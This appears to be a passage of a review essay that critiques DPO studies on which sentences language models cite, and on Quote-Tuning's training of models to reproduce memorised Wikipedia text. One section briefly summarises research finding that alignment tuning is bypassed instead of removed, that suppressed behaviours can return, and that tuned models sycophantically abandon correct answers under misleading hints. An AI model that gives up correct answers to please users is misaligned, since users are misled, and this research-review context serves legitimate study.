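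In an earlier test by Ando and colleagues, crowdworkers were better than GPT-4 at picking the tagged sentence from a pair. This counts against the idea that models learned the tag so thoroughly in pretraining that it distorts their choices, since GPT-4 should then have had an advantage. But the crowdworkers judged very few pairs, and GPT-4 is much older than most of the models in the later study.

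The most serious gap in the evidence is that Ando and Harada didn't compare any models whose training text is known. They note that Mistral Large and Command R+ chose tagged sentences only slightly more often than people did, and suggest that the developers may have corrected for the bias. Those models might also have seen fewer tags or have a weaker preference for medical claims, and we can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what was in their training text.

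A preference for medical content is at least as good an explanation as the tags, and both could contribute. A model may also have learned its caution about health from medical websites or later safety training, neither of which has much to do with Wikipedia.

### Choosing between two sentences and citing in an answer

A model writing an answer has to decide whether each statement needs a citation, but a forced choice between two sentences shows only which one needs a citation more. Two models could make the same choice for every pair even if one added citations to a tenth of its statements and the other to nearly all of them.

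People and models both ask for many citations when they judge one sentence at a time. When Redi and colleagues showed Wikipedia's editors random sentences from featured articles, the editors wanted a citation for 255 of the 335 sentences with valid responses, or 76%. Baigutanova and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on sentences, half of which had a citation in the original article. Their precision and recall figures imply that the model asked for a citation in about 73% of cases. One reason Ando and Harada give for their study is the danger of giving users too many citations, but we can't tell from their pairs how many would be too many.

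People comparing the sentences in each pair also could not answer "both", "neither" or "it depends", though one of these would have been the natural answer for many pairs. Someone who wanted a source for both sentences, or for neither, still had to choose one, and that choice counts as much as one made with a strong preference.

Research on other kinds of preference suggests that forcing models to choose changes their answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, notes this effect, although researchers disagree about its direction. When GPT-4 could answer freely in spot checks from an earlier benchmark, five out of six of its answers favoured neither side.

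Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of those answers in at least 48% of comparisons, and some did so every time. The researchers also compared each model's ranking of the values with its choices in realistic dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2 when every choice was forced. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to choose between the abstract values, which removed the weakest preferences. When models could decline in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they rarely committed to either option.

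These results are about moral values, so the figures don't apply to citations. But they show that a model's choice between two items in the abstract may be a poor guide to its behaviour in context, and that the findings depend on which options the researchers allow.

Ando and Harada's pairs also lack context. Neither sentence answers a question, and the two are unrelated. In a real answer, the user's question affects which statement matters most. In the opening section's answer about Gabby's coma, "three months" needs a source because it is what the user wanted to know. If that sentence were paired with one about a drug's side effects, most people would probably say the one about the drug needs a source more.

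Whether a sentence should get a citation also depends on the answer around it and the sources available. A citation takes up space, the model may have no suitable source to attach, and a second citation may add nothing if the previous sentence already cites the same page. People choosing between two isolated sentences have no reason to consider any of this, so a model could learn their choices perfectly and still put its citations in the wrong places.

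## Training five models on human choices of what to cite

Ando and Harada used about half of their human choices to train five of the eleven models and kept the rest for testing. After training, three of the five agreed with people on roughly five or six more pairs in every hundred, and the other two hardly changed. Ando and Harada conclude that DPO can weaken the influence of training data such as Wikipedia. But they report only agreement after training, which can rise without a model choosing tagged sentences any less often.

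### From a human choice to a training example

The researchers used 1,206 pairs for training, 100 for validation and 1,288 for testing. These add up to 2,594, two fewer than the dataset contains. They balanced the split so that each of the 28 combinations of tag groups has about 46 test pairs.

Suppose a person saw these two sentences and decided that A needed a citation more:

- A: "The usual adult dose is 400 mg three times a day."
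- B: "Many critics regard the album as her best."

The prompt contains both sentences and asks which should get the citation. The chosen answer is A and the rejected answer is B. DPO, with β = 0.1, then makes A more probable relative to B than it was before fine-tuning.

The paper doesn't give the wording of the prompt or the form of the answer. The model might reply with a letter or copy out the whole sentence, since the length limits leave 256 tokens for the answer, enough for either. The form matters because a letter is usually one token, while the probability of a whole sentence also depends on its length and wording. The paper also doesn't specify whether each training pair appeared in both orders. A small model that usually picks the first option could improve just by learning to stop.

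To save memory, the researchers trained LoRA adapters (short for low-rank adaptation) instead of the models' own weights. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, which are the only parts that training changes. With Ando and Harada's settings, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + 2BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. Training so few weights limits how much the model can change, but it is often enough to teach the model a new task.

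Training could run for up to 20 passes through the data, and the researchers kept the version that did best on the validation pairs. An agreement rate measured on only 100 pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points, so if they used agreement to choose the version, the choice depended heavily on chance.

### How much agreement rose

The paper gives each result as a relative change, without the agreement rates. The table converts these changes using each untrained model's rate on the full dataset. The last two columns are approximate because the untrained models may have scored slightly differently on the test half.

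| Model | Relative change | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | +11.8% | 50.0% | 55.9% | +5.9 |
| Llama 3B | +9.1% | 56.3% | 61.4% | +5.1 |
| Mistral Large | +9.7% | 59.6% | 65.4% | +5.8 |
| Mistral Small | −0.2% | 57.3% | 57.2% | −0.1 |
| Llama 70B | −1.6% | 61.6% | 60.6% | −1.0 |
| Mean | +5.76% | 57.0% | 60.1% | +3.1 |

The 11.8% improvement reported in the paper's introduction is for Llama 1B alone. That model started at chance, and training brought it only to about the level of the untrained Llama 3B. Mistral Large's 65.4% is more impressive because it is higher than the rate for any of the eleven untrained models.

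With 1,288 test pairs and agreement near 60%, the standard error of a single rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1288}} = 0.014$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. If we treat the rates before and after training as independent, the standard error of the change is about 1.9 points. The three large gains are each more than two and a half times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The changes for Mistral Small and Llama 70B are well within the margin of error.

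A paired test would be more precise, because each model answered the same questions before and after training. Llama 1B's gain amounts to 76 pairs. If it changed its answer on 300 pairs, 188 for the better and 112 for the worse, the standard error would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9. But the test requires the answers to individual pairs, which the researchers have not released. They also report only one result per model, so we can't tell how much a second training run would differ.

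Some of the gain could come from learning which tag groups people favour. If we always pick the group that people chose more often in each combination of groups, we match about 57% of their choices. This is a slight overestimate, because we derived and tested the rule on the same choices. Llama 1B could have reached 55.9% by learning little more than these preferences. Llama 3B and Mistral Large did better, so they must have used something else about the sentences, though they may have known much of it before training.

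Ando and Harada also break the results down by tag group. These are the approximate changes in points for the three models that improved and for Llama 70B:

| Group | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Mistral Large | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | +1.6 | +3.9 | +6.9 | −3.2 |
| Sic | +4.2 | +5.1 | +5.0 | −1.6 |
| Doubt | +9.5 | +11.1 | +4.9 | −1.9 |
| Vague | +7.4 | +4.1 | +9.4 | −3.9 |
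| Point of view | +3.4 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Medical | +8.1 | +1.0 | +6.1 | −3.5 |
| Jargon | +6.6 | +5.6 | +7.1 | +2.7 |
| Unclear | +6.8 | +5.7 | +5.5 | +1.2 |

Each figure in this table comes from about 322 test pairs, so the standard error of a change is nearly four points. The figures within each column vary no more than that. The results are consistent with each model improving, or failing to improve, by about the same amount in every group. They are not good evidence for patterns such as training helping most with doubtful claims.

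### New preferences or more decisive answers

A model can agree with people more often without changing which sentence it favors in any pair. Ando and Harada sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, so a model that gives sentence A a 75% probability still answers B a quarter of the time.

Suppose a model gives the person's choice the higher probability on 60% of pairs, and that the higher probability is always 75%. Its expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%. If training raises the 75% to 95% and changes nothing else, expected agreement rises to 59%. That four-point rise would be most of the gain for any of the three models that improved.

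Experiments with DPO support this worry. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained models on a general collection of preference pairs. They counted how often training corrected pairs in which the starting model gave the rejected answer the higher probability. At the point of lowest validation loss, Pythia 2.8B had corrected fewer than 10% of these pairs. Training had mostly widened the probability gap on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

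If Ando and Harada's gains came only from corrected rankings, the three models would have had to correct a net 12–14% of their errors on pairs they had not seen in training. This is possible, because their task is simpler than ranking whole replies, but more decisive answers probably account for part of the improvement. Repeating the test at a temperature of zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer, would show how much.

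### Why Llama 70B did not improve

The simplest explanation is chance. The 95% interval for Llama 70B's change runs from about −5 to +3 points, so a small real gain is possible, but a gain as large as Mistral Large's is unlikely.

Another possibility is that Llama 70B was already close to the best achievable agreement, which is unknown. But Mistral Large started two points lower and ended at about 65%, which suggests that Llama 70B still had room to improve.

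Llama 70B may also have been too confident in its mistakes. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO corrects a wrongly ranked pair only when the loss on that pair falls below

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

where $c$ is the amount by which the rejected answer's log-probability exceeded the chosen answer's in the starting model. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. If the starting model gave the rejected sentence a 60% probability, the loss only has to fall to 0.673. If it gave that sentence 99%, the loss has to fall to 0.490, which requires a much larger change to the model. A confident model would also gain little from becoming more decisive. This would explain the result, but the paper doesn't report the models' probabilities, so it remains a guess.

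The training settings could be at fault too. The paper lists the same learning rate, adapter rank and batch size for all five models. Settings that work for a model with 1 billion parameters may not suit one with 70 billion.

### Did DPO weaken Wikipedia's influence?

Ando and Harada don't report how often the trained models chose tagged sentences, so they haven't shown that DPO reduced the models' preference for them. They don't report these rates for sentences with numbers or names either. Llama 70B had the largest excess of tagged sentences among the five models, at 16 points, and was one of the two that didn't improve.

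The missing rates can't be inferred from higher agreement. Suppose people choose the tagged sentence in 59 of 100 pairs that each contain one, and a model chooses it in 75. The model could agree with people on as few as 34 pairs or as many as 84, depending on which pairs these are. Its agreement could therefore rise a lot without any change in how often it chooses tagged sentences.

DPO may even push the rate the wrong way, because it can amplify a slight preference, as in the earlier calculation for Search Arena's votes. If the tag were the only relevant difference between two sentences and 58.7% of people chose the tagged one, ideal training with β = 0.1 would multiply a model's odds of choosing that sentence by about 34. A model that started with no preference would then choose it 97% of the time.

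As with those votes, this is an upper estimate, but it shows that agreeing with people and matching their selection rates are different goals. When people slightly prefer one option, a model maximises agreement by choosing it every time. Ando and Harada describe DPO as a way to calibrate judgements of cite-worthiness, which would also require the rates to match.

The researchers call DPO a "first approach" but don't try another, such as SFT on the chosen answers. If the answers are just A or B, the chosen answer already reveals the rejected one, so SFT might work equally well. They also don't train on the same pairs with the choices shuffled, which would show how much a model gains from practising the task without learning anything about people's preferences. Finally, they didn't ask the trained models to write answers with citations, so it is unknown whether the training changed where the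 models cite.

Ando and Harada posted the paper in February 2026 and marked it as a work in progress. They plan to release the data and code once a journal or conference accepts the paper. Nobody seems to have published a replication. The closest later study, by Hou and colleagues, doesn't train models on choices between sentences.

### Does tuning remove a pretrained habit or mask it?

Even if the trained models had chosen tagged sentences less often, they could still have kept the tendency in a form that later training might bring back. LoRA does keep it, because the original weights are unchanged and deleting the adapter restores the old model. No published experiment seems to have tested whether the tendency to cite tagged sentences returns when the adapter stays and training continues, but there is research on other behaviors.

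Some evidence suggests that pretraining is hard to override. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models separately on their own and each other's instruction data, using three random seeds for each combination. It then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. But on a scale from 0 (no grouping) to 1 (perfect grouping), the scores were only 0.10 for pretraining and 0.03 for fine-tuning data, so neither explains the biases very well. The experiment also used supervised examples, not preference pairs.

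*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) did use preference pairs. The researchers had reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom". When the researchers trained both kinds on the same preference data, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. It took around 100,000 pairs to mostly close the gap, and even that wasn't enough with a third base model, Qwen.

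Ando and Harada had 1,206 training pairs, about eighty times fewer than Christian and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair, because all of Ando and Harada's pairs were about citations, while Christian and colleagues used general preference data that contained little about love or freedom. Training on targeted data should take far fewer examples. Even so, so few pairs are unlikely to have erased a habit learned from millions of Wikipedia pages.

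But a finished chatbot's habits may also come from training after pretraining. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether misleading hints, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, made models abandon a correct one. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B did this on about 5,950 questions, and the pretrained version on only 11. Four of the five model families showed the same pattern, all except Qwen. All the Llama models in Ando and Harada's study were already instruction-tuned, so their preference for tagged sentences could also have developed after pretraining. Running the same test on the pretrained versions would be an easy way to check.

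When tuning does suppress a behavior, traces usually remain. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make a small GPT-2 model less toxic. They found that the abilities behind the toxic text were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and that a simple change brought the toxicity back. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines how later DPO and reinforcement learning affect habits that models picked up during SFT. The habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, in ways the researchers could not predict, but they generally did not disappear.

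*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) applied the same SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to two versions of the open model OLMo 2, only one of which had been trained on certain documents. About nine tenths of the raw statistical signal that distinguished the two versions remained afterwards. A model trained on millions of tagged sentences may therefore still carry evidence of them after DPO, although that evidence doesn't necessarily affect which sentences it cites.

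It is less clear whether suppressed habits come back by themselves. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on a smaller number of negative ones. The models that had seen the most positive reviews changed back the fastest, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This shows that the training is easy to reverse on purpose, but ordinary further training doesn't usually push directly against what a model has just learned.

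*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which researchers trained models to ignore misleading hints and then fine-tuned them on harmless, unrelated instructions. Depending on the method, Gemma lost between 19% and 45% of its improvement. The original Gemma, which had not been trained to ignore hints, also followed them more often after the fine-tuning. Once the researchers subtracted this increase, the remaining loss was no larger than the variation between training runs. Without that control, the loss could easily have been mistaken for a return of the old habit.

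Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that when later tuning had undone a trained behaviour, models relearned it much faster than they had first learned it. If DPO on citation preferences works the same way, a developer whose model had drifted from those preferences could restore them with less training than before.

### An experiment that would decide it

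As a first step, Ando and Harada could report, without collecting new data, how often their five trained models choose tagged sentences in the test half, separately for medical and other sentences. The test half has about 322 pairs with a medical sentence, enough to make it obvious if Llama 70B's excess of 16 points had disappeared among them.

To find out whether the habit came from Wikipedia's tags, researchers would have to control the models' training data. They could continue pretraining an open model on two versions of Wikipedia, one with the "Citation needed" tags and one without. They would then give both resulting models the same instruction tuning and DPO on human choices, using several random seeds. They would remove the tags from the test sentences so that neither model could use them to answer.

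The key measurement is the gap between the two versions, meaning how much more often the one that read the tags chooses tagged sentences. After DPO, both versions would go through further training on unrelated material. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses such a test for other behaviours, with 6,000 examples of worked reasoning. Copies that skipped DPO would get the same further training, to separate a relapse from its general effects. The possible results are easy to tell apart:

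| What is true | Gap before DPO | Gap after DPO | Gap after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tags never mattered | No | No | No |
| DPO leaves their influence intact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO masks it | Yes | No | Yes |
| DPO removes it | Yes | No | No |

About 1,500 test pairs, each with one tagged sentence, would be enough to detect a five-point gap 80% of the time. Several people should judge each pair. Adding one group of models trained by SFT and another trained on shuffled choices would show whether DPO, or even the human preferences, made the difference.

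Finally, all the models should answer ordinary questions with a set of sources available, to test whether training on pairs of sentences changes where they cite.

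## Training a model to quote the Wikipedia text it remembers

Ando and Harada used DPO to counter a habit that they traced to Wikipedia text in models' training data. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) use DPO for almost the opposite purpose. Their method, Quote-Tuning, trains a model to repeat more of the Wikipedia text it remembers. They argue that copied text is easier to verify than a paraphrase because software can look it up in a trusted collection. GopherCite copied its quotations from retrieved pages in its prompt, whereas a quote-tuned model quotes from memory.

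### Choosing answers by how much they copy

The researchers took 20,000 questions from Natural Questions that come with a Wikipedia paragraph as the reference answer. For each question, they sampled 32 answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured how much of each answer appears word for word in Wikipedia. They then looked for a preference pair in which the quoted share of the chosen answer was over 10 percentage points higher than that of the rejected one, and the answers' lengths differed by less than 10%. If several pairs qualified, they kept the one with the highest average quoted share. If none did, they dropped the question.

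Suppose four of the answers to a question look like this:

| Answer | Share quoted | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 |
| B | 55% | 102 |
| C | 48% | 104 |
| D | 20% | 98 |

A and B are too similar to form a pair. A and C qualify, with an average of 54%, and so do A and D, with an average of 40%. The software picks A and C, so the model learns from two answers that both quote a lot.

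Software assigned these preference labels, and no person judged the quotes. The software doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so it would rank a false answer made of Wikipedia phrases above a correct one in the model's own words.

Zhang and colleagues used the model's answers as the chosen answers, rather than Wikipedia's paragraphs, because DPO works better on text that the model might write and because a quotation inside an answer already fits the question. They also tried fine-tuning on the reference paragraphs and found it ineffective, though they give no figures. GopherCite's researchers had a similar experience when they built training examples from the same dataset.

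### How the software finds copied text

The measure of quotation is the QUIP-Score, which Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, introduced a year earlier. It divides an answer into overlapping strings of 25 characters, or about five words, and gives the share of those strings that occur anywhere in Wikipedia:

$$\mathrm{QUIP} = \frac{\text{strings in the answer that occur in Wikipedia}}{\text{all strings in the answer}}$$

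The Wikipedia sentence "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar won the award a record six times" has 52 characters, so it contains 28 strings of 25 characters, each starting one character after the last. A model that copies the sentence exactly scores 100%. If the model writes "seven" instead of "six", at least 20 of its 30 strings still match, so the false sentence scores at least 67%. A true paraphrase, such as "nobody has received this honour more often than Abdul-Jabbar", would probably score close to zero.

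The software uses a Bloom filter, which works like a long row of switches, to look up strings quickly. A tiny filter might have ten switches, all off at first. Two fixed formulas turn any string into two switch numbers, and the software stores the string by turning on those two switches. To look up a string later, the software checks whether both of that string's switches are on.

| String | Its switches | In the collection? | Result of the lookup |
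|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 7 | Yes | Found |
| Second | 4 and 9 | Yes | Found |
| Third | 2 and 5 | No | Not found, because switch 5 is off |
| Fourth | 4 and 7 | No | Found, by mistake |

*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) explains that such a filter can report a string that was never stored but cannot miss one that was. A real filter has enough switches to make mistakes rare. It also uses much less memory than counting Wikipedia's strings in the ordinary way, which Weller and colleagues estimate would take about 1.5 terabytes.

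Ordinary writing scores above zero because it shares many short phrases with Wikipedia. Weller and colleagues found that documents drawn at random from The Pile averaged 17%, while whole Wikipedia articles averaged 99.9%.

### How much more the models quoted

The table compares four ways of getting answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The second row uses a prompt with an instruction to use only information from Wikipedia. The third row is best-of-n, scored by the QUIP-Score. The researchers trained only on Natural Questions, so the ELI5 figures measure how well the training transfers to another kind of question.

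| Method | Quoted, Natural Questions | Quoted, ELI5 | Length, Natural Questions | Length, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.9% | 26.8% | 116 | 180 |
| Prompt naming Wikipedia | 36.2% | 28.0% | 130 | 226 |
| Best-of-32 | 50.4% | 37.6% | 110 | 174 |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5% | 41.4% | 118 | 180 |

Quote-Tuning raised the share of quoted text by about 55% on both sets, relative to the original model. The 130% rise in the paper's abstract comes from a different task, in which the plain pretrained Llama-2-7B continues a text. Its score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%.

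Three other models gained less than Llama 2 did on Natural Questions. Llama 3.1 8B went from 33.0% to 43.0%, Gemma 2 9B from 30.0% to 44.9%, and Starling 7B from 33.8% to 44.4%. One possible reason is that the researchers tuned β for Llama 2, settling on 0.05, but used the default of 0.1 for the others. A higher β keeps a model closer to its starting point.

Best-of-32 sampling shows that the model could already write answers that were half quotation before fine-tuning, though it usually didn't. After fine-tuning, a single answer quotes slightly more than the best of 32 did before. The model itself had produced all the Wikipedia text in the fine-tuning data, so a fairly small push towards answers that quote seems to have been enough to make it reproduce passages it had already memorized.

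However, some of the increase could come from style. A model that learns to write like an encyclopedia will use more stock encyclopedia phrases, whether or not it remembers a particular article. Scoring the same answers against articles written after the model was trained would show how much style contributes. Zhang and colleagues also had to presume that Llama 2 was trained on Wikipedia, because Meta has not published the training data.

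A model that quotes more does not necessarily recall more facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares methods of training models to answer factual questions from memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4%, while DPO reached only 30.5%. The DPO preference pairs were not about quotation, but the result is a reason to measure recall separately from quotation.

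### Whether the answers improved

Zhang and colleagues report that answer quality stayed about the same or improved slightly. On Natural Questions, the overlap with the reference answer's wording (a score called ROUGE-L) rose from 22.4 to 24.2. But the reference answers there are Wikipedia paragraphs, so a model that quotes more Wikipedia will tend to score higher even if its answers are no more correct. On ELI5, where the reference answers come from Reddit, ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 18.8 to 18.3. The fluency measure also favors quoting Wikipedia, because it rates text by how predictable it is to another language model, and well-known Wikipedia passages are very predictable.

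TruthfulQA gives better evidence because it doesn't reward similarity to Wikipedia. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. For example, the original model answered that the sun looks yellow from space, while the tuned model answered white. The share of informative answers fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, partly because the tuned model declined more often. When asked whether rats are good at cooking, it replied that it had no information. Declining can't explain the rise in truthful and informative answers, since an answer had to be informative to count. However, fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers, and chance could produce a gain almost as large as these five points on a test of about 800 questions.

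Weller and colleagues had earlier looked for a link between quotation and accuracy. They checked by hand 50 answers from each of four QUIP-Score ranges. Hallucinations made up 20% of the answers in the lowest range and 6% in the highest, a difference of seven answers. A topic's popularity could explain part of this, because models quote more and answer better when a question is about something that appears often in their training text.

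### What a match doesn't tell the reader

A Bloom filter records that a string occurs in Wikipedia, but not which article contains it. *Data Portraits* (2023), which introduced this kind of filter for training data, describes it as only a membership test. Quote-Tuning adds no links or markers either, so its answers have no citation recall or precision to measure. Software could highlight the matching text, but the reader would still have to search for the article.

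A second index could supply the missing source. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model that writes code, uses a Bloom filter as a quick first check and a searchable copy of the training data to find where the code came from. Short matches are harder to trace because a five-word phrase may occur in hundreds of articles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish a few long quotations from many short ones, so a high-scoring sentence could combine phrases from unrelated pages. Even the right article might not help a reader who wants the original evidence, since many training collections leave out Wikipedia's footnotes.

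A match with Wikipedia also doesn't show that a statement is current. Both models were asked when the 14th season of *Grey's Anatomy* comes out. The original model wrongly gave a date in 2018. The tuned model gave the correct date, 28 September 2017, and 79% of its answer matched Wikipedia, but it also said the season was "currently ongoing" when it had ended years earlier.

Matching Wikipedia's text also doesn't show that an answer is useful. When asked where the saying "monkey's uncle" comes from, the tuned model replied that the origin was uncertain and probably dated from the late 19th or early 20th century. More than half of the answer matched Wikipedia, but it left out the most useful fact on the page, which is that the earliest known example comes from an Ohio newspaper in February 1925.

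### Asking for Wikipedia in the prompt

Weller and colleagues got models to quote more without any training by adding a sentence to the question. Their best prompt was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." With ChatGPT, this raised the QUIP-Score on Natural Questions from 32.8% to 37.0%, and exact-match accuracy from 32.9% to 33.9%. Asking for information from Reddit instead lowered the QUIP-Score to 26.5%, so the effect depended on the source named and not just on the prompt's length.

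On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same prompt added only 1.3 points and made the answers longer, while Quote-Tuning added 19.6 points. The model's size may explain part of this difference, since Weller and colleagues found that the prompt had little or no effect on small models and worked better on larger ones. Comparing the two methods on a model this small therefore probably favours training, and the gap might be narrower on a current large model.

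The prompt is also easier to change than a quote-tuned model. Weller and colleagues used it to ask for text from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and from the US tax code, where the score rose from 4.4% to 13.3%. A quote-tuned model is trained to favour one collection, which is a drawback if users like Wikipedia less than its editors do, as Search Arena's votes suggest.

Neither method guarantees a correct answer. In one test, GPT-J was given the words "only you can" and had to complete Smokey the Bear's slogan, "only you can prevent forest fires". With the Wikipedia prompt it answered "remember", and its explanation contained more Wikipedia text than before.

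### Training a model to name the document

Other researchers have trained models to name the source of what they remember. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every document an identifier during pretraining. It then uses some of the documents to teach the model to cite identifiers in its answers, and tests whether the model can also cite the rest. That experiment used invented biographies with a simple, uniform structure.

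In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang and colleagues used real documents, with titles as identifiers and synthetic questions to link those titles to facts. The table shows citation precision, in percent, for four collections. All rows except the last are for Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | arXiv papers | New fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
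| Titles attached to documents | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Synthetic questions as well | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

Wikipedia is unusual in that models can cite it fairly well without special training. Huang and colleagues suggest that models memorise its article titles in pretraining, and that the titles are easy to guess because they usually name the subject. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters named a supporting Wikipedia article for 60% of trivia questions but answered only 35% correctly, so it often named a supporting article for a question it got wrong.

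The zeros for GPT-4.1 are partly unfair, because a language model made up many of the web pages' titles for this experiment and GPT-4.1 could not have known them. But the arXiv titles are real, and GPT-4.1 got none of those right either, though its answers scored 93% for accuracy.

Even with the synthetic questions, about seven in ten of the table's citations were wrong. Some errors occur because the model chooses a title that only sounds right. It gave the correct date for a 2023 basketball game in Copenhagen, but cited the article "Copenhagen" from a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, which couldn't have mentioned the game. But the model doesn't only guess from titles. In a separate experiment on the fictional documents, precision was 56% when the right title closely resembled the statement, and still 40% when hundreds of other titles resembled it more.

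Another test from the same paper shows that remembering a text is not enough to cite it. Repeating the fictional documents more often in training raised the model's accuracy at naming a document from its full text from 27% to 75%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the synthetic questions, accuracy reached 95% on the first task and 54% on the second. A quote-tuned model may therefore reproduce a passage perfectly but be unable to name the article it came from.

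Training a model to name documents from memory takes more data than Quote-Tuning, which needs at most one preference pair per question. The synthetic data was seven times the size of the original documents. Training on the fictional documents alone also made the model forget things, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 50.5%. Good retrieval still works better than memory. On the fictional documents, answers were correct 62% of the time with good retrieval, 32% from memory, and 20% with poor retrieval.

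In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models for the easier task of naming the dataset behind a response. The models chose among five datasets and were right about 96% of the time, slightly less often than a small separate classifier (about 98%). Naming the dataset helps developers find which data caused a bad habit, but a reader gains little from learning that a statement came from "Wikipedia".

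The alternative is to look for the source after the model has answered. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained models on invented encyclopedia articles, so that the researchers knew where the answers came from. They then tested methods of ranking the articles by how well they support each answer. They conclude that tests must separate articles that support an answer from articles that merely share its topic or wording. Confusing the two is the same mistake as citing "Copenhagen" for the basketball game.

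None of these scores proves that the model learned a fact from the document it names, since the same fact may occur in many others. Abbas and colleagues ran into a related problem with retrieved passages. Their best detector of answers from memory measured whether the model could have answered that way, not whether it did.

### References recalled from memory favour famous papers

Models also inherit patterns in what people cite. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from papers at four AI conferences and asked GPT-4 to suggest them from memory. The papers had appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their reference lists. Its suggestions resembled the authors' choices but favoured highly cited papers even more. This difference remained after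 the researchers accounted for year, venue, title length and number of authors. The references GPT-4 invented had similar characteristics to the real ones.

Later work finds the same preference in newer models. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing. The models cited popular and older papers too often. This was especially true where the human authors were contrasting their work with someone else's, where they tended to cite recent, specialised papers. But people often cite authors in their own social circle, and the models cited more widely in that respect.

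Such a bias is hard to spot in a single list. *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* (Mobini, Holst and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's reference lists for 10,000 papers with the real ones. A classifier that used only how the papers cite one another told the two apart about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One that also used the content of titles and abstracts reached 93%.

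Models' memory for Wikipedia text is uneven in a similar way to their memory for the scientific references in these experiments. Weller and colleagues found that ChatGPT quoted more when the names in a question and its answer often appeared together in training text. Quote-Tuning could strengthen this pattern, because it favors whichever answer the model can recite more closely. For a question about treating a disease, that might be the answer about the best-known drug, even if a newer one works better.
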